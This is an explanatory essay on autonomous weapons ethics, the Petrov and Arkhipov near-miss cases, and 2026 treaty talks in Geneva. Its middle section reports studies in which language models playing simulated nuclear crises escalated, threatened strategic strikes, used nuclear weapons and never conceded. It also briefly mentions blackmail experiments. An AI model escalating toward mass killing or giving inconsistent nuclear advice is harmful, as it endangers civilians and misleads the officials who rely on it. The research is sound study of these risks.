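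In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch extended the objection to policing and border control. It argues that autonomous weapons violate dignity by reducing people to data, and that a machine can't understand the value of a life it takes. It also raises objections about consequences, such as the risk that people will avoid protests if armed machines patrol them. Evidence, or at least different machines, could answer those objections, but neither could answer the claim about dignity.

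Ordinary weapons can also kill without anyone considering the individual victim, which is a difficulty for the dignity argument. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills 20 kilometres away, and a landmine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A defender of the argument can reply that someone chose the artillery target, but someone also chooses where to send an autonomous drone and what it may attack. The moral difference between the drone and the artillery seems greatest when a commander releases the drone over a wide area for days, and small when it hits one identified tank a minute after launch.

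*Robots and Respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and looks to just war theory for a firmer basis for objecting to autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that even enemies owe each other a minimal kind of respect, which requires a relationship between people. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

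### What Stanislav Petrov did

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were extremely tense. Petrov told them it was a false alarm. Ground radar detected no missiles in the following minutes, and investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

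Petrov said afterwards that he'd had a funny feeling in his gut and had not been certain. He also said that he expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. His unease may have led him to look for these reasons, or it may have come from them.

A machine without gut feelings could have reached the same answer by calculation, but its lack of feeling would have mattered less than the numbers its designers had given it. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, the satellites detect 99% of attacks, and they raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then means a 9% chance of an attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if a programmer in Moscow had set the initial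 chance at 1 in 100 because of the political tension, the final figure would be 9%, which a nervous government might consider high enough to act on.

The case is better evidence for the value of delay. Petrov's judgement helped because radar still had time to confirm it, and because the alarm went to a person instead of triggering a launch automatically. The case doesn't show that he prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. If he had reported an attack, officers above him and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and one of them might have waited too.

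It also doesn't show that feelings usually push people towards restraint. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one crew member's account, the exhausted and furious captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Others on board remembered events differently. If the first account is right, the captain's anger nearly led him to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov's composure prevented it. We also know about these two men because the torpedo wasn't fired, and we can't tell how many officers in their position would have fired it.

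### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations of eight invented nations over 14 turns, with the same model controlling every nation in a game. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without assistant training, whose written explanation for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons and might as well use them.

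In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on many decisions, but the models were more aggressive on some. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices, which suggests that the models were poor substitutes for people with particular temperaments. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

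In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move of its own, and then chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

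In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% of the games reached the level of threatening a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, even when it was losing badly. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

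GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak on a scale that ends at 1,000 rose from 175 to 900. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Even so, a model that seems peaceful in one test may not be in another.

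The 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use. The scale ranks threatening a strategic attack above using tactical nuclear weapons, so a model that went straight to the threat seems to count as having crossed the threshold for tactical use without firing anything. In one game Claude chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on short written scenarios with a fixed list of answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

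Part of the gap arises because one study's rate is per game and the other's is per answer. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, so a 2% chance of nuclear use at every choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rest must come from other differences between the studies, such as whether the opponent fights back.

### Is missing fear the reason?

Payne suggests that the models may escalate because they don't feel people's horror of nuclear weapons. Fear certainly affected Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a model that has only read about Hiroshima may treat a nuclear strike as one more move. But the scoring in Payne's game is a simpler explanation for much of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Suppose a gap of 100 on the scale was worth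 half a point. A player who kept choosing 125 against an opponent at 450 would lose in four turns. Both sides also lost forces after heavy fighting, but the rules didn't count civilian deaths. A human player who only wanted to win might well have escalated too.

The prompts pushed in the same direction. They cast one side as the aggressor, described one leader as a risk-taker, and in some scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Jensen and colleagues, whose test had no score, could measure such effects separately. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by at most 8 percentage points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference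 may reflect real policies, since a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined in detail mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

That suggests the training text is another influence. Models are trained on decades of Cold War strategy in which experts discuss small nuclear strikes as a practical option. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons might explain that difference, which a general lack of fear would not.

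The scoring and the prompt don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because models facing the same rules behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly. Differences in training probably explain this, but the companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

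Nobody has tested the fear explanation directly. Researchers could do so by steering a model's "afraid" pattern up or down while it played the same game under the same rules. Anthropic steered other patterns this way in its blackmail experiments. If the model escalated less when the pattern was turned up, that would support Payne's suggestion. But more fear might also increase escalation. In Payne's scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn, and a more frightened model might have done so even sooner.

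The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues also had no human players for comparison, and people can be quite willing to use nuclear weapons in hypothetical scenarios. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of the Americans surveyed approved of an imaginary nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Presumably most of them could feel fear and pity, but those feelings may not restrain people much until the danger seems real. It is therefore hard to say how a model's lack of emotion makes its choices in a game different from a person's.

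The results matter most for models that advise people. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but an official may still ask a model for options. In their escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once could not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. This problem would exist even in a model that feared nuclear war.

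### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for using that draft as the basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

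Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block any decision.

Member countries met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. Magnus Løvold, who works for the campaign group Lex International, tracked changes to the text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he describes a late version that would have had countries "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The final text has countries "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and does not specify the instrument's legal status.

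The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons international law already forbids and which ones countries can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called it watered down. Countries were drafting parts of an agreement under the 2023 mandate and are now drafting the agreement itself, with a target of 2028. They still haven't promised to ban anything, and Russia or the United States can veto the result.

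The disagreement between Arkin and his critics affects what such an agreement should contain. If the main concern is the number of civilian deaths, countries could allow autonomous weapons that pass strict tests and limit where and how long they operate. If a machine should never decide to kill a person, countries would have to ban weapons that target people, however accurate they are. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and restricting the rest, for example to attacking military objects in places without civilians.

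Løvold thinks that countries serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this with the 1997 treaty, which they negotiated outside the convention after talks inside it had produced only weaker limits. No single country could veto that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left.
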